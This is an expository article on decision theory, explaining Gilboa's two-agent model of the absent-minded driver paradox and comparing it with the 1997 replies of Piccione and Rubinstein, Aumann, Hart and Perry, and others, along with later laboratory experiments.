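# Gilboa's two-agent solution to the absent-minded driver paradox

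## The driver's plan and his second thoughts at the intersection

The absent-minded driver paradox is a puzzle in decision theory about a person who has to make the same choice up to twice and cannot tell whether he is making it for the first or second time. Before setting out, he sits in a bar and works out the best plan. He learns nothing unexpected on the road, yet when he recalculates at an intersection, a different plan has a higher expected payoff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) introduced the example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, and the same volume of the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* carried several replies. In one of them, the economist Itzhak Gilboa addressed the conflict between the driver's two calculations by replacing him with two separate agents.

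### The drive home

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two intersections look alike to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this, and Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device that would keep count for him.

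In game theory, the two intersections belong to the same information set, a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart when at one of them. A rule of behaviour has to prescribe the same thing at every point in the set, so the driver cannot carry out the plan "continue at the first, exit at the second".

A decision maker has perfect recall if his current information set always lets him work out which information sets he has been through and what he did at each. Otherwise he has imperfect recall. In most examples of imperfect recall, a person forgets an earlier choice or piece of news. The driver's case is more unusual because a single trip can pass through the same information set twice. This is called absentmindedness, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still defines it essentially as Piccione and Rubinstein did.

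The word "absent-minded" suggests a failing memory, but the model does not depend on one. A driver may picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that the one ahead is the seventeenth. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents have the same interests, act at different moments and follow common instructions.

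### The plan from the bar

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomize. He then has two plans. Always exiting takes him off the highway at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and always continuing takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Neither plan gets him home, and the better one is to continue.

A random device improves his prospects, provided he uses it afresh at each intersection. A single coin toss in the bar would only choose between the two plans he already has, and no mixture of 0 and 1 is better than 1. With a new toss at every intersection, the first can come out "continue" and the second "exit", and that brings him home. Let p be the probability of continuing at an intersection. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

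4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of the expected payoff curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. No other rule does as well when judged from the bar, so p = 2/3 is the planning-optimal rule.

Randomizing rarely helps a lone decision maker. Isbell had shown that without absentmindedness it never does better than the best deterministic plan, and Piccione and Rubinstein repeat the proof. If each course of events passes through an information set at most once, the expected payoff is a linear function of the probabilities the decision maker chooses there, so it is highest when one action is chosen with certainty. Absentmindedness adds a term in the square of p, so the payoff can peak at a probability between 0 and 1. Tewolde and colleagues state more generally that finding the best strategy under imperfect recall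 amounts to maximizing a polynomial, and that absentmindedness raises its degree.

### Second thoughts

Suppose the driver, again without a random device, has planned always to continue and arrives at an intersection. Since his plan takes him through both intersections, he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an expected payoff of 2. If he sticks to his plan, he gets 1, so he would rather exit.

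That conclusion is unstable too. If he reasons that he would also have exited at the first intersection, then he must be at the first one now, and he should continue after all.

One might suspect that the trouble comes from denying him a random device. It does not. Let the driver follow the planning-optimal rule, p = 2/3, and let a be the probability he gives, on reaching an intersection, to its being the first. If he can choose a new p for this intersection and any later one, his expected payoff is

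a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is the value of being at the second intersection, where exiting yields 4 and continuing yields 1. The best choice is p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero where that is negative. It equals 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning the driver is certain that he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call this belief unreasonable, and it is hard to disagree, because his rule takes him past the first intersection two times out of three.

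Their main answer sets a by frequencies. If the driver makes the trip 900 times with p = 2/3, he comes to the first intersection 900 times and to the second 600 times. So 900 of his 1,500 visits are to the first, and a = 3/5. For any rule p, a = 1/(1 + p). This formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating probabilities on evidence, but only in its notation, because the denominator counts expected visits and can be greater than one.

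With a = 3/5, the driver's best choice is p = 1/3. At the intersection, he calculates that keeping p = 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to p = 1/3 is worth 1.8. But if he evaluates p = 1/3 at the bar, before setting out, it is worth only 1, the same as never exiting.

Piccione and Rubinstein admit that they have no firm view on the right beliefs, and they consider another method. This method fixes the probability of each complete trip in advance and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. At p = 2/3 this gives a = 2/3, and the driver would then switch to p = 5/12, which still conflicts with his original plan.

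The rival method can also lead its user to accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a fair coin toss sends a traveller down a short road with one intersection or a long road with two. All three intersections look alike, and he always continues. The rival method gives the single intersection a probability of 1/2, so at every intersection he accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the short road and costs him $1 otherwise. He wins $1.10 on the short road but loses $2 on the long one, where he bets twice. A traveller with frequency-based beliefs gives each of the three intersections a probability of 1/3 and turns the bet down.

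Piccione and Rubinstein call a rule time consistent if it is still best at an intersection when the driver can change it for this and all later intersections. Putting a = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best choice shows that a driver who follows p would rather follow 2/3 − p/2. The two are equal only at p = 4/9, so this is the only time-consistent rule.

| Rule the driver follows (p) | Worth from the bar | Probability that this is the first intersection | Rule he would rather follow |
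|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27, about 1.19 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The only time-consistent rule is therefore different from the best plan. With perfect recall this cannot happen, because a strategy is then optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that their criterion is very strong, because it assumes that the driver at an intersection can commit himself for the rest of the trip. That assumption is naive if he knows that he may revise his plan again at the next intersection.

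### Two principles in conflict

People often abandon good plans, and economists could already explain this by a change in tastes or new information. Neither explanation applies to the driver, because he wants the same things at the intersection as he did in the bar, and he learns nothing by reaching an intersection that he knew for certain he would reach. As Piccione and Rubinstein observe, the only thing that has changed since he made the plan is that the time to carry it out has come.

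They attribute the paradox to a conflict between two principles that each look harmless. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless his information or preferences have changed. A driver who follows this principle keeps to p = 2/3. The second is that a person should maximize expected payoff at every moment, given his beliefs at that moment. A driver who follows this one departs from his plan. The two principles never conflict under perfect recall, so a theorist does not need to choose between them in that case.

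Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) restate the conflict using a computer program in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the commentators. The driver runs the program at each intersection, and it gives him the rational probability of continuing. He can then type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program's answer is 2/3, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, then typing N gives him a higher expected payoff for some replacement probabilities, even though it seems that a driver who trusts the program should always type Y. Typing N never raises his expected payoff if the answer is 4/9, and 4/9 is the only answer that passes this test. Piccione and Rubinstein do not conclude that 4/9 is correct, and they remark that it is easy to devise another test that 4/9 fails.

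In the same reply, they defend the version without a random device against the suggestion that it is of little interest. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which may not include a randomizing device. They consider the paradox no weaker in this simpler version.

One possible way out is to give up the second principle in cases like this one. Piccione and Rubinstein point to Leonard Savage's theory of decision under uncertainty, in which a "state" describes the world independently of what the agent does. "I am at the second intersection" is not such a state, because its probability depends on how the driver behaves at the first, and he behaves the same way at both. Perhaps, then, he should not weigh expected payoffs over the two intersections. They mention this resolution only briefly and spend more effort on another, which treats the driver as more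 than one agent.

### One driver as several selves

The idea of dividing a decision maker into selves is older than the paradox. Strotz (1955) wrote in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He studied a person who spreads his consumption over time and gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. Unless this person discounts the future at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today will not look best tomorrow, even if everything turns out as he expected.

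A person who foresees the trouble can bind himself in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine and forgoing the interest. Or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Economists now treat this second strategy as a game between the person's selves at different times. An equilibrium is a plan that no self wants to depart from. According to He and Zhou (2021) in *Who Are I*, Strotz derived such a plan without formally defining the equilibrium.

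Strotz's selves disagree because they have different preferences, whereas the driver's selves share the same preferences and differ only in when they act. To apply the multiself approach here, Piccione and Rubinstein assign a separate player to each information set and give every player the decision maker's payoffs. With perfect recall, this makes no substantive difference, because a strategy that no single player can improve on is optimal overall.

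The guarantee fails with imperfect recall. Suppose a person chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Going right twice is best, and going left twice is second best. If each self expects the other to go left, neither gains by going right alone, so both go left. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that such equilibria can fall short of the optimum by any amount.

The driver has only one information set, so one player would control both intersections, and the result is p = 4/9 again. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore modify the approach, crediting discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson. In their version, a self controls only the present visit and assumes that, if the driver has to choose again, its "twin-self" will follow the original rule whatever happens now.

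Suppose that rule is p = 2/3, so a = 3/5. Exiting now yields 4 if this is the second intersection, so its expected payoff is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing yields 1 if this is the second intersection. If it is the first, the twin exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

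If the driver's plan is to continue with probability p, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p at the first intersection and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The sum, 4 − 6p, is the slope of the payoff curve he drew up in the bar. That slope is zero at the top of the curve, so continuing and exiting tie under the optimal plan. Tewolde and colleagues state the general form of this result, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal strategy passes the modified test. The tie depends on the driver's beliefs, however. With the rival method's a = 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the plan fails.

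The modified approach removes the inconsistency, and Aumann, Hart and Perry soon advocated it under the name action-optimality. Piccione and Rubinstein were less sure. The result depends on the driver assuming at an intersection that his conduct at the next one is already settled, whatever he is considering now. If he instead assumes that whatever rule he adopts now, he will adopt again, the consistent rule is p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein found some intuitive appeal in both assumptions and considered neither "universally valid". The disagreement has lasted, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* still describes applying the multiself idea to absentmindedness as controversial. Piccione and Rubinstein did think that a driver able to commit himself in the bar should obviously commit to the best plan. They wrote of the paradox itself, after reading all the replies, that they were "still confused about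 its resolution".

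## Gilboa's model of 1997: two agents in an unknown order

Piccione and Rubinstein kept both intersections in one information set and asked what the driver at one should assume about his conduct at the other. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the information set itself. He argues that theorists can and should write every decision problem so that no information set contains two decision points on the same path (one complete course of events), and that doing so avoids the paradox. In his view, this rule follows from the "classical lore" of decision theory. The driver's two calculations conflict because the usual model of his trip breaks the rule, which theorists had followed without often stating it.

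Gilboa objects to the model, not to the idea that a driver could be forgetful. A driver may well be unable to tell two intersections apart, so Gilboa needs a different model that keeps this ignorance and still obeys the rule.

### What counts as a state

In Savage's theory, a decision maker chooses among acts without knowing the true state of the world. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, gives the example of a person who may end up in either an osteria or a sushi and ramen bar tonight. An act specifies what the person will eat in each.

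This way of describing a choice works only if exactly one state holds and the choice does not affect which one. The states "I am at the first intersection" and "I am at the second intersection" meet neither condition. They are not mutually exclusive when judged from the bar, because every trip that reaches the second intersection has also reached the first. Under the planning-optimal rule, p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3. These probabilities add up to 5/3, but those of mutually exclusive events cannot total more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves pointed out the second failure, that the state depends on the choice.

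Gilboa's rule removes both faults. If each path meets an information set at most once, the decision maker cannot be at two of its points on the same trip. He also chooses only after events have brought him to one of the points, so his choice cannot affect which one.

Gilboa cites earlier work on people whose tastes change, by Peleg and Yaari (1973), Hammond (1976), and Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler (1995). Economists already treated such a person as several players, and Gilboa does the same with a driver whose tastes never change. Piccione and Rubinstein quote his statement that "the language of agents is appropriate whenever a dynamic game is concerned."

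### Two agents and a coin toss

The game has two players, agent A and agent B, who both stand for the driver. Each receives the driver's full payoff, wherever the trip ends. Chance determines, with equal probability, which agent acts at the first intersection. The other acts at the second, if the trip gets that far.

Neither agent sees the toss. An agent who gets a turn does not know whether the other has already had one. Agent A continues with probability p and agent B with probability q. They randomize independently, and each takes the other's probability as given. They have no planning stage in which to agree on a rule.

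Each agent now has his own information set. Agent A's contains two decision points, one where he acts first and one where he acts second after B has continued. These follow different outcomes of the coin toss, so no single trip passes through both. Since an agent acts at most once, he has no earlier choice to forget, and the game has perfect recall. The model represents the driver's uncertainty about where he is as the agents' uncertainty about how the coin fell.

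Neither agent is assigned to a particular intersection. The problem would be much easier if A always acted at the first and B always at the second. Each would then know where he was, so A would continue, B would exit, and they would get home every time for a payoff of 4. *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* (2024) formalizes Gilboa's model with two moves and two scenarios. In one scenario, a given move comes first, and all three destinations are still possible. In the other, the same move comes second, and only home and the motel remain. Neither move comes before the other in both scenarios.

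The economists Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, call this a team approach and compare it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's treatment of bridge as a game for two players. The comparison is helpful, although Gilboa splits one person into two agents, while von Neumann and Morgenstern combine the two people in each partnership into one player.

### Three equilibria

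If A acts first, the trip passes the first intersection with probability p. B then exits with probability 1 − q, for a payoff of 4, or continues with probability q, for a payoff of 1. This is worth p(4 − 3q). If B acts first, the trip is worth q(4 − 3p) by the same reasoning. Each order has a probability of 1/2, so the expected payoff that the agents share is

2p + 2q − 3pq.

When both agents use the same rule, q = p, this becomes 4p − 3p², the driver's own payoff curve from the bar.

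With B's rule fixed, the shared payoff rises with p at the rate 2 − 3q. A therefore does best to continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and to exit for certain if q is above 2/3. He is indifferent only at q = 2/3. The same holds for B with p and q exchanged. An agent who randomizes in equilibrium must be indifferent, so the other must continue with probability exactly 2/3. The other is then randomizing too, so the first must also use 2/3. This makes (2/3, 2/3) the only symmetric equilibrium. Its payoff is 4/3, the same as that of the driver's best plan.

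The game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Each agent's strategy is the best response to the other's.

| Continuing probabilities (A, B) | Dangerous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |

In the asymmetric equilibria, the outcome depends on the coin toss that decides which agent acts first. The driver gets home if the agent who continues acts first, but turns off into the dangerous area if the other agent does.

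A payoff of 2 is better than 4/3, but the driver cannot get it, as Piccione and Rubinstein observe. He would have to behave differently at two intersections that look the same to him. Suppose a road crew painted one intersection red and the other blue, and tossed a coin to decide which colour went first. The driver could then plan to continue at red and exit at blue, for an expected payoff of 2. He still could not infer the order from the colours, but he could attach a different instruction to each. Gilboa's model needs no colours because each of its two agents can be given a different instruction. To recover the driver's plan from the game, we must also assume that both agents follow the same rule, which is reasonable if both are meant to be the same man.

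The payoffs near (2/3, 2/3) also show why symmetry is needed. If one agent alone changes his rule, the shared payoff stays at exactly 4/3. If both raise their continuing probability by a small amount d, or both lower it by d, the payoff falls by 3d². If one raises it by d and the other lowers it by d, the payoff rises by 3d². The driver has one rule for both intersections, so he can only change both probabilities in the same direction, and 2/3 is his best choice. It would be a poor choice for two agents who could coordinate, because they could gain by choosing different probabilities.

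The time-consistent rule, p = 4/9, is not an equilibrium here, because if one agent continues with probability 4/9, the other does better to continue for certain. The results differ because the driver who arrived at 4/9 was revising his choice at the present intersection and any later one, whereas an agent in this game can revise only a single choice.

Without a random device, the game has no symmetric equilibrium. If both agents always continue, the payoff is 1, and either could raise it to 2 by exiting. If both always exit, the payoff is 0, and either could raise it to 2 by continuing. The symmetric solution therefore depends on randomization and does not resolve the version of the paradox in which the driver must choose to continue or exit without randomizing.

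### What an agent learns from getting a turn

One agent's decision now fits the form that Savage's theory requires. For agent A, a state specifies how the coin fell and the result of B's random device at B's intersection, neither of which depends on what A does. The probabilities below assume that B uses q = 2/3.

| State, from agent A's side | Probability | Payoff if A continues | Payoff if A exits |
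|---|---|---|---|
| A is first, B would continue | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| A is first, B would exit | 1/6 | 4 | 0 |
| A is second, B continues | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| A is second, B exits | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Before the trip begins, continuing and exiting are each worth 4/3 to A. In the last state, B has already left the highway, so A never gets a turn and the payoff is 0 whatever his rule is.

When A gets a turn, he can therefore rule out the last state, which leaves the other three, whose total probability is 5/6. A acts first in 1/2 of all trips, so the probability that he is first, given that he has a turn, is 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 3/5. The driver reached the same belief by counting visits, but here it follows from the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, applied to mutually exclusive events.

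The two calculations agree because the driver's 1,500 visits in 900 trips become 750 turns for each agent, and 450 of A's turns come first. For a general rule q, A's belief that he is first is 1/(1 + q). This belief depends on B's rule, not his own, so A can consider any change to his own rule without revising his belief about where he is.

When A gets a turn, continuing and exiting are each worth 8/5 to A. The calculation is the same one Piccione and Rubinstein made for the driver and his twin-self, but they had to assume that the twin's conduct was already settled. In the two-agent game, taking the other's conduct as settled requires no special assumption about psychology, because the other agent is a separate player.

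A's plan and action agree for any value of q, not just at the equilibrium. When A gets a turn, he rules out one state, in which continuing and exiting both yield 0. Ruling it out raises the expected value of both acts by the same factor, so whichever was better before the trip is still better at the intersection.

### Why the trip seems to gain value

A second form of the driver's paradox involves no change of plan. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, asked how much the trip is worth to a driver who keeps to his best rule throughout. In the bar he values it at 4/3, but at an intersection, with frequency-based beliefs, he values it at 8/5. As Piccione and Rubinstein report the puzzle, the driver in the bar would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, yet he would refuse it at the first intersection, even though he had known all along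 that he would reach one.

The extra value comes from counting long trips twice. A trip that ends in the dangerous area includes one intersection, while a trip that ends at home or at the motel includes two. If every visit to an intersection counts equally, the probability of the dangerous area falls from 1/3 to 1/5, while the probability of home rises from 2/9 to 4/15 and that of the motel from 4/9 to 8/15. Only the longer trips have a positive payoff, so the average payoff rises.

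Grove and Halpern compared this with the rival method of setting beliefs, which divides each trip's probability among its intersections. The value then stays at 4/3, but, oddly, the driver would have to believe that if he is at the first intersection, he will exit there with probability 1/2, although his random device makes him exit with probability 1/3. Grove and Halpern conclude that under absentmindedness, the expected value of a game in the middle of play is not well defined without further assumptions. They argue that some reasonable assumptions remove the inconsistency, and that those needed to support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations also remove the appearance of paradox.

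In the two-agent game, the value also rises from 4/3 to 8/5, but here it rises because an agent who gets a turn has had good news, like a ticket holder who has survived the first round of a lottery. Half of the trips that end in the dangerous area do so before he can act, and once he has a turn he knows that this is not one of them. He gets a turn with probability 5/6, and the trip is then worth 8/5 to him. With probability 1/6 he gets no turn and the trip is worth 0, so the average is 5/6 × 8/5 + 1/6 × 0 = 4/3.

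In *More Absentmindedness*, the economist Bart Lipman (1997) considered this a very clear "resolution" of Grove and Halpern's puzzle. The quotation marks are his, and the caution seems right. The calculation explains why an agent's valuation changes, but the driver is certain to reach an intersection, so nothing in his experience corresponds to never getting a turn. To accept the explanation, he has to think of himself at an intersection as one of two agents who might not have had a turn.

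The higher valuation can also lead him to refuse an offer he should accept. Suppose that at every intersection someone offers 1.5 to end the trip there. An agent who expects the other to refuse will refuse too, since 8/5 is more than 1.5, and both then get an expected payoff of 4/3. If each expects the other to accept, neither gains by refusing, and they get 1.5. Both outcomes are symmetric equilibria. The driver, deciding in the bar, would resolve to take the money at the first intersection.

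## Replies in 1997 and the experiments that followed

Gilboa's two agents cannot agree on a rule before the trip, so they can miss an outcome that a driver planning in the bar would choose. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, also limited what can be changed at an intersection, but they kept a single driver who plans first and acts later. They found the example "provocative and worth having" and Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis of it questionable. In their view, the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent.

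### One driver, one action at a time

Piccione and Rubinstein quote the core of the argument, which is that a driver at an intersection "can determine the action only there", and not at the other intersection. He also knows that any reasoning that holds at one intersection must hold at the other. He therefore has to take his action at the other intersection as given, while expecting it to come from the same reasoning he is using now.

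A rule is action-optimal if a driver who expects to follow it at the other intersection can do no better than to follow it here. Let q be the probability with which he expects to continue at the other intersection, and p the probability he chooses now. He believes with probability 1/(1 + q) that he is at the first intersection. If he is, continuing takes him to the second, where his prospects are worth 4 − 3q, so his present choice is worth p(4 − 3q). If he is already at the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. Weighted by his beliefs, the expected payoff is

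[4q + 2p(2 − 3q)] / (1 + q).

If q is below 2/3, his expected payoff rises with p, so he should continue for certain. If q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. In both cases, his choice here differs from what he expects to do at the other intersection. The two probabilities can be equal only at q = 2/3, where every choice of p is worth 8/5. The best plan from the bar is therefore also the only action-optimal rule. If he cannot randomize, no rule is action-optimal, just as Gilboa's game then has no symmetric equilibrium.

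A tie gives the driver no reason either to leave his plan or to follow it. On the road, continuing for certain looks as good as p = 2/3. For Aumann, Hart and Perry, the reason to use 2/3 comes from the driver's planning at the bar, since coordination between the intersections "can take place only before he starts out". He picks the best rule there, and at an intersection he only has to confirm that he cannot improve on it by acting differently now.

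The result that the best plan is always action-optimal depends on the usual assumption that information sets divide the decision points into groups that don't overlap. Board (2003) constructed a counterexample without this assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*.

Piccione and Rubinstein had stressed that the driver learns nothing by reaching an intersection. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) showed that the driver's probabilities can still change. A passenger with no control over the car knows that it continues at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. Before the trip, he assigns probability 1/4 to the car passing both. At an intersection, he assigns it 1/3, because he may already have passed one.

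Now someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both intersections. He should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, and buy it at an intersection, where it gains $3.33. He can calculate at the start that buying a ticket at every intersection gains $5 on average, because he holds two tickets if the car gets past the first intersection and only one if it doesn't. Buying at the start and buying at the intersections are different plans, so he can value them differently without contradicting himself.

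### The same calculation

Lipman observed that Gilboa and Aumann, Hart and Perry were "making essentially the same argument". Deck and Sarangi explain the point by saying that both end up doing precisely the same calculations, and a little algebra confirms it. In Gilboa's game, the agents share an expected payoff of 2p + 2q − 3pq, where p is one agent's continuing probability and q is the other's. Continuing for certain instead of exiting therefore adds 2 − 3q. An agent gets a turn with probability (1 + q)/2, and when he gets none, the payoff is 0. To an agent who has a turn, the trip is therefore worth

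(2p + 2q − 3pq) × 2/(1 + q) = [4q + 2p(2 − 3q)] / (1 + q),

which is exactly the formula for Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver. In both models, the gain from continuing is proportional to 2 − 3q. When both choices follow the same rule, this becomes 2 − 3p, which is half the slope of the payoff curve from the bar.

The two models reach this formula from different assumptions. In Gilboa's game, another player chooses q, so an agent can take it as fixed, but nothing in the game makes the agents behave alike. Aumann, Hart and Perry have only one driver, so his two choices must match, but they need to justify varying one while holding the other fixed. Their model also has a planning stage, which Gilboa's lacks, that can select the best rule when several are action-optimal.

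### Objections to the two agents

Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that specific assumptions make the paradox disappear. They pressed Gilboa hardest on why anyone should accept those assumptions as the only correct reading of the story.

Piccione and Rubinstein complain that Gilboa's language of agents rules out, by definition, a driver who controls what he does at a later intersection. Such control is possible in other settings, even when information is lost. In an example they use against another reply, an officer who can see the battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer but can still tell him whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember what he decided to do about it.

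The driver, however, cannot easily send himself such an order without also revealing where he is. If he replaces p = 2/3 with p = 1/3 at the first intersection and remembers the change at the second, he can infer that he has already passed an intersection. To avoid this, he would also have to forget his original plan, or have a device carry out the new rule for him, as the computer program does in Piccione and Rubinstein's variant. Gilboa can fairly answer that these are extra assumptions, but his model is then right only for drivers who do not meet them.

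Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anybody would see himself as "having two selves equally likely to be called to act first". They write that most game theorists think of a game as a physical description of a situation, and that it can also represent how the players perceive the situation. They think Gilboa's game does neither. A defender can reply that the coin toss need not be part of anyone's thinking. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver arrives at the same beliefs and payoffs without it, so the toss can serve only as a way of calculating them by the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. But a defender who argues this way gives up Gilboa's claim to have found the right formulation of the problem, and that claim was what Piccione and Rubinstein mainly criticised.

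Their remaining objection concerns the asymmetric equilibria, whose payoff of 2 the real driver cannot achieve. Requiring both agents to follow the same rule removes these equilibria but brings back the question of control. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, ask why an agent who considers a different choice should expect the other to stick to the original one. The agents are the same person at different times, with the same reasoning ability, so if one changed his mind, the other probably would too.

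Piccione and Rubinstein had made a similar point against Aumann, Hart and Perry, who dismissed control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". They asked what mysterious process convinces a driver that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The best answer is probably that his choice now may be evidence about his choice at the other intersection but does not cause it. This answer persuades only those who think a rational person should consider only what his action causes.

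Milano and Perea credit Gilboa with one advantage. His is the only earlier account they discuss that meets both of Savage's conditions on states.

### No single correct model

Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies by whether the driver plans before the trip and how much of his later behaviour he controls at an intersection. In another reply, the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli let a decision maker revise his present action and his actions in situations that his original plan would never reach. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in his own reply, let him revise the whole plan, but only on his first visit to an information set.

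| Account | Plans before the trip? | What the driver can change at an intersection | Consistent rule (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's time consistency | Yes | This choice and any later one | 4/9 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This choice, and choices his plan would never reach | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | The whole plan, but only at the first intersection | 2/3 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This choice only | 2/3 |
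| Gilboa | No | This choice only | 2/3 |

Four of the five accounts support the plan from the bar, but for incompatible reasons. Piccione and Rubinstein found Halpern's account especially hard to follow. If a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that this must be his first opportunity to do so, he should also infer something from being content with the plan, but Halpern's assumption doesn't provide for that.

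Aumann, Hart and Perry complained that nobody had yet produced an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compared this complaint to demanding a real example of the barber in the logical paradox, who shaves exactly those who don't shave themselves.

Lipman thought that much of the discussion assumed, confusingly, that only one model of how a forgetful person sees his situation can be correct. Piccione and Rubinstein fully agreed. Their position seems the most sensible one on the replies of 1997, because the story leaves open what the driver remembers of his plan and whether he can commit himself while driving. It also leaves room for experiments, which can at least show how people behave when these details are fixed.

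### Two people in the driver's place

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absent-minded. They could still test Gilboa's model, because his players do not have to be forgetful. As Deck and Sarangi describe the experiment, two people formed a team and received identical payoffs wherever the trip ended. One, chosen at random, was responsible for the decision at the first exit, and the other for the decision at the second. Each had to decide without knowing which exit was theirs or whether their partner had already chosen.

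When Huck and Müller repeatedly rematched the subjects at random, they found strong support for the symmetric equilibrium, which corresponds to the plan the driver makes at the bar. Pairs who stayed together settled on one of the asymmetric equilibria, in which one person exits and the other continues.

Both results fit Gilboa's game. Partners who stay together can learn who exits and who continues. Strangers have no basis for taking different roles, just as a driver who cannot tell two intersections apart has no basis for treating them differently. Random matching therefore adds the symmetry that Gilboa's game needs but does not itself impose. Even then, average behaviour near the equilibrium does not prove that individuals randomize, because each subject would face the same odds if the right share of people always continued and the rest always exited.

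Deck and Sarangi point to another difficulty, which is that the second agent in the experiment is a real person. Gilboa's agents are parts of one man, so neither has another person to consider. A subject who exits, however, risks a partner's money as well as their own, and many experiments have found that people care about what others receive. Other research suggests that subjects also like to leave others the opportunity to make a decision. Exiting first takes that opportunity away, so Huck and Müller's subjects may have exited less often than they would have alone.

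### Making one person forget

Deck and Sarangi removed the partner and tried to make individuals forget. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in busy places such as the student union, and gave them handheld computers. In each of 30 five-second periods, a subject saw a road map with three payoffs and chose whether to exit or stay on the highway. At the same time, the subject had to match a letter for 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The subject's choice on a map's first appearance applied to the first exit, and the choice on its second appearance applied to the second exit.

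In a memory test that followed, subjects correctly classified an average of 7.53 of 14 maps as seen or new, not counting maps from the first and last periods. Guessing would give an average of 7. Memory was certainly poor, but Deck and Sarangi's conclusion that recall was no better than guessing is slightly too strong, because the small difference in the average is statistically significant in one of their own tests.

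The table shows the choices on four maps. The first has the driver's payoffs with $1 added to each.

| Payoffs in dollars (first exit, second exit, end) | Best continuing probability | Exited both times | Exited, then continued | Continued, then exited | Continued both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 2/3 | 51% | 14% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 3/4 | 59% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 22% | 14% | 20% | 43% |
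| 2, 5, 4 | 1 | 44% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

If everyone had followed the best plan on the driver's map, only 11% would have exited both times. In fact 51% did, a result far from the symmetric equilibrium of Gilboa's game. In a final phase, subjects made one choice that applied to both exits. On the driver's map, 54% of subjects planned to continue in this phase but had taken the first exit when they made their choices one at a time.

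Deck and Sarangi see the paradox in these figures. But subjects also exited too often on the map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, where the best plan is always to continue and planning and acting should not conflict. Some of the exiting may therefore have come from haste or confusion. The comparison with the planning phase is also uneven, because subjects on the road could choose differently at each exit, while a plan had to prescribe the same action at both.

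### Plans compared with choices

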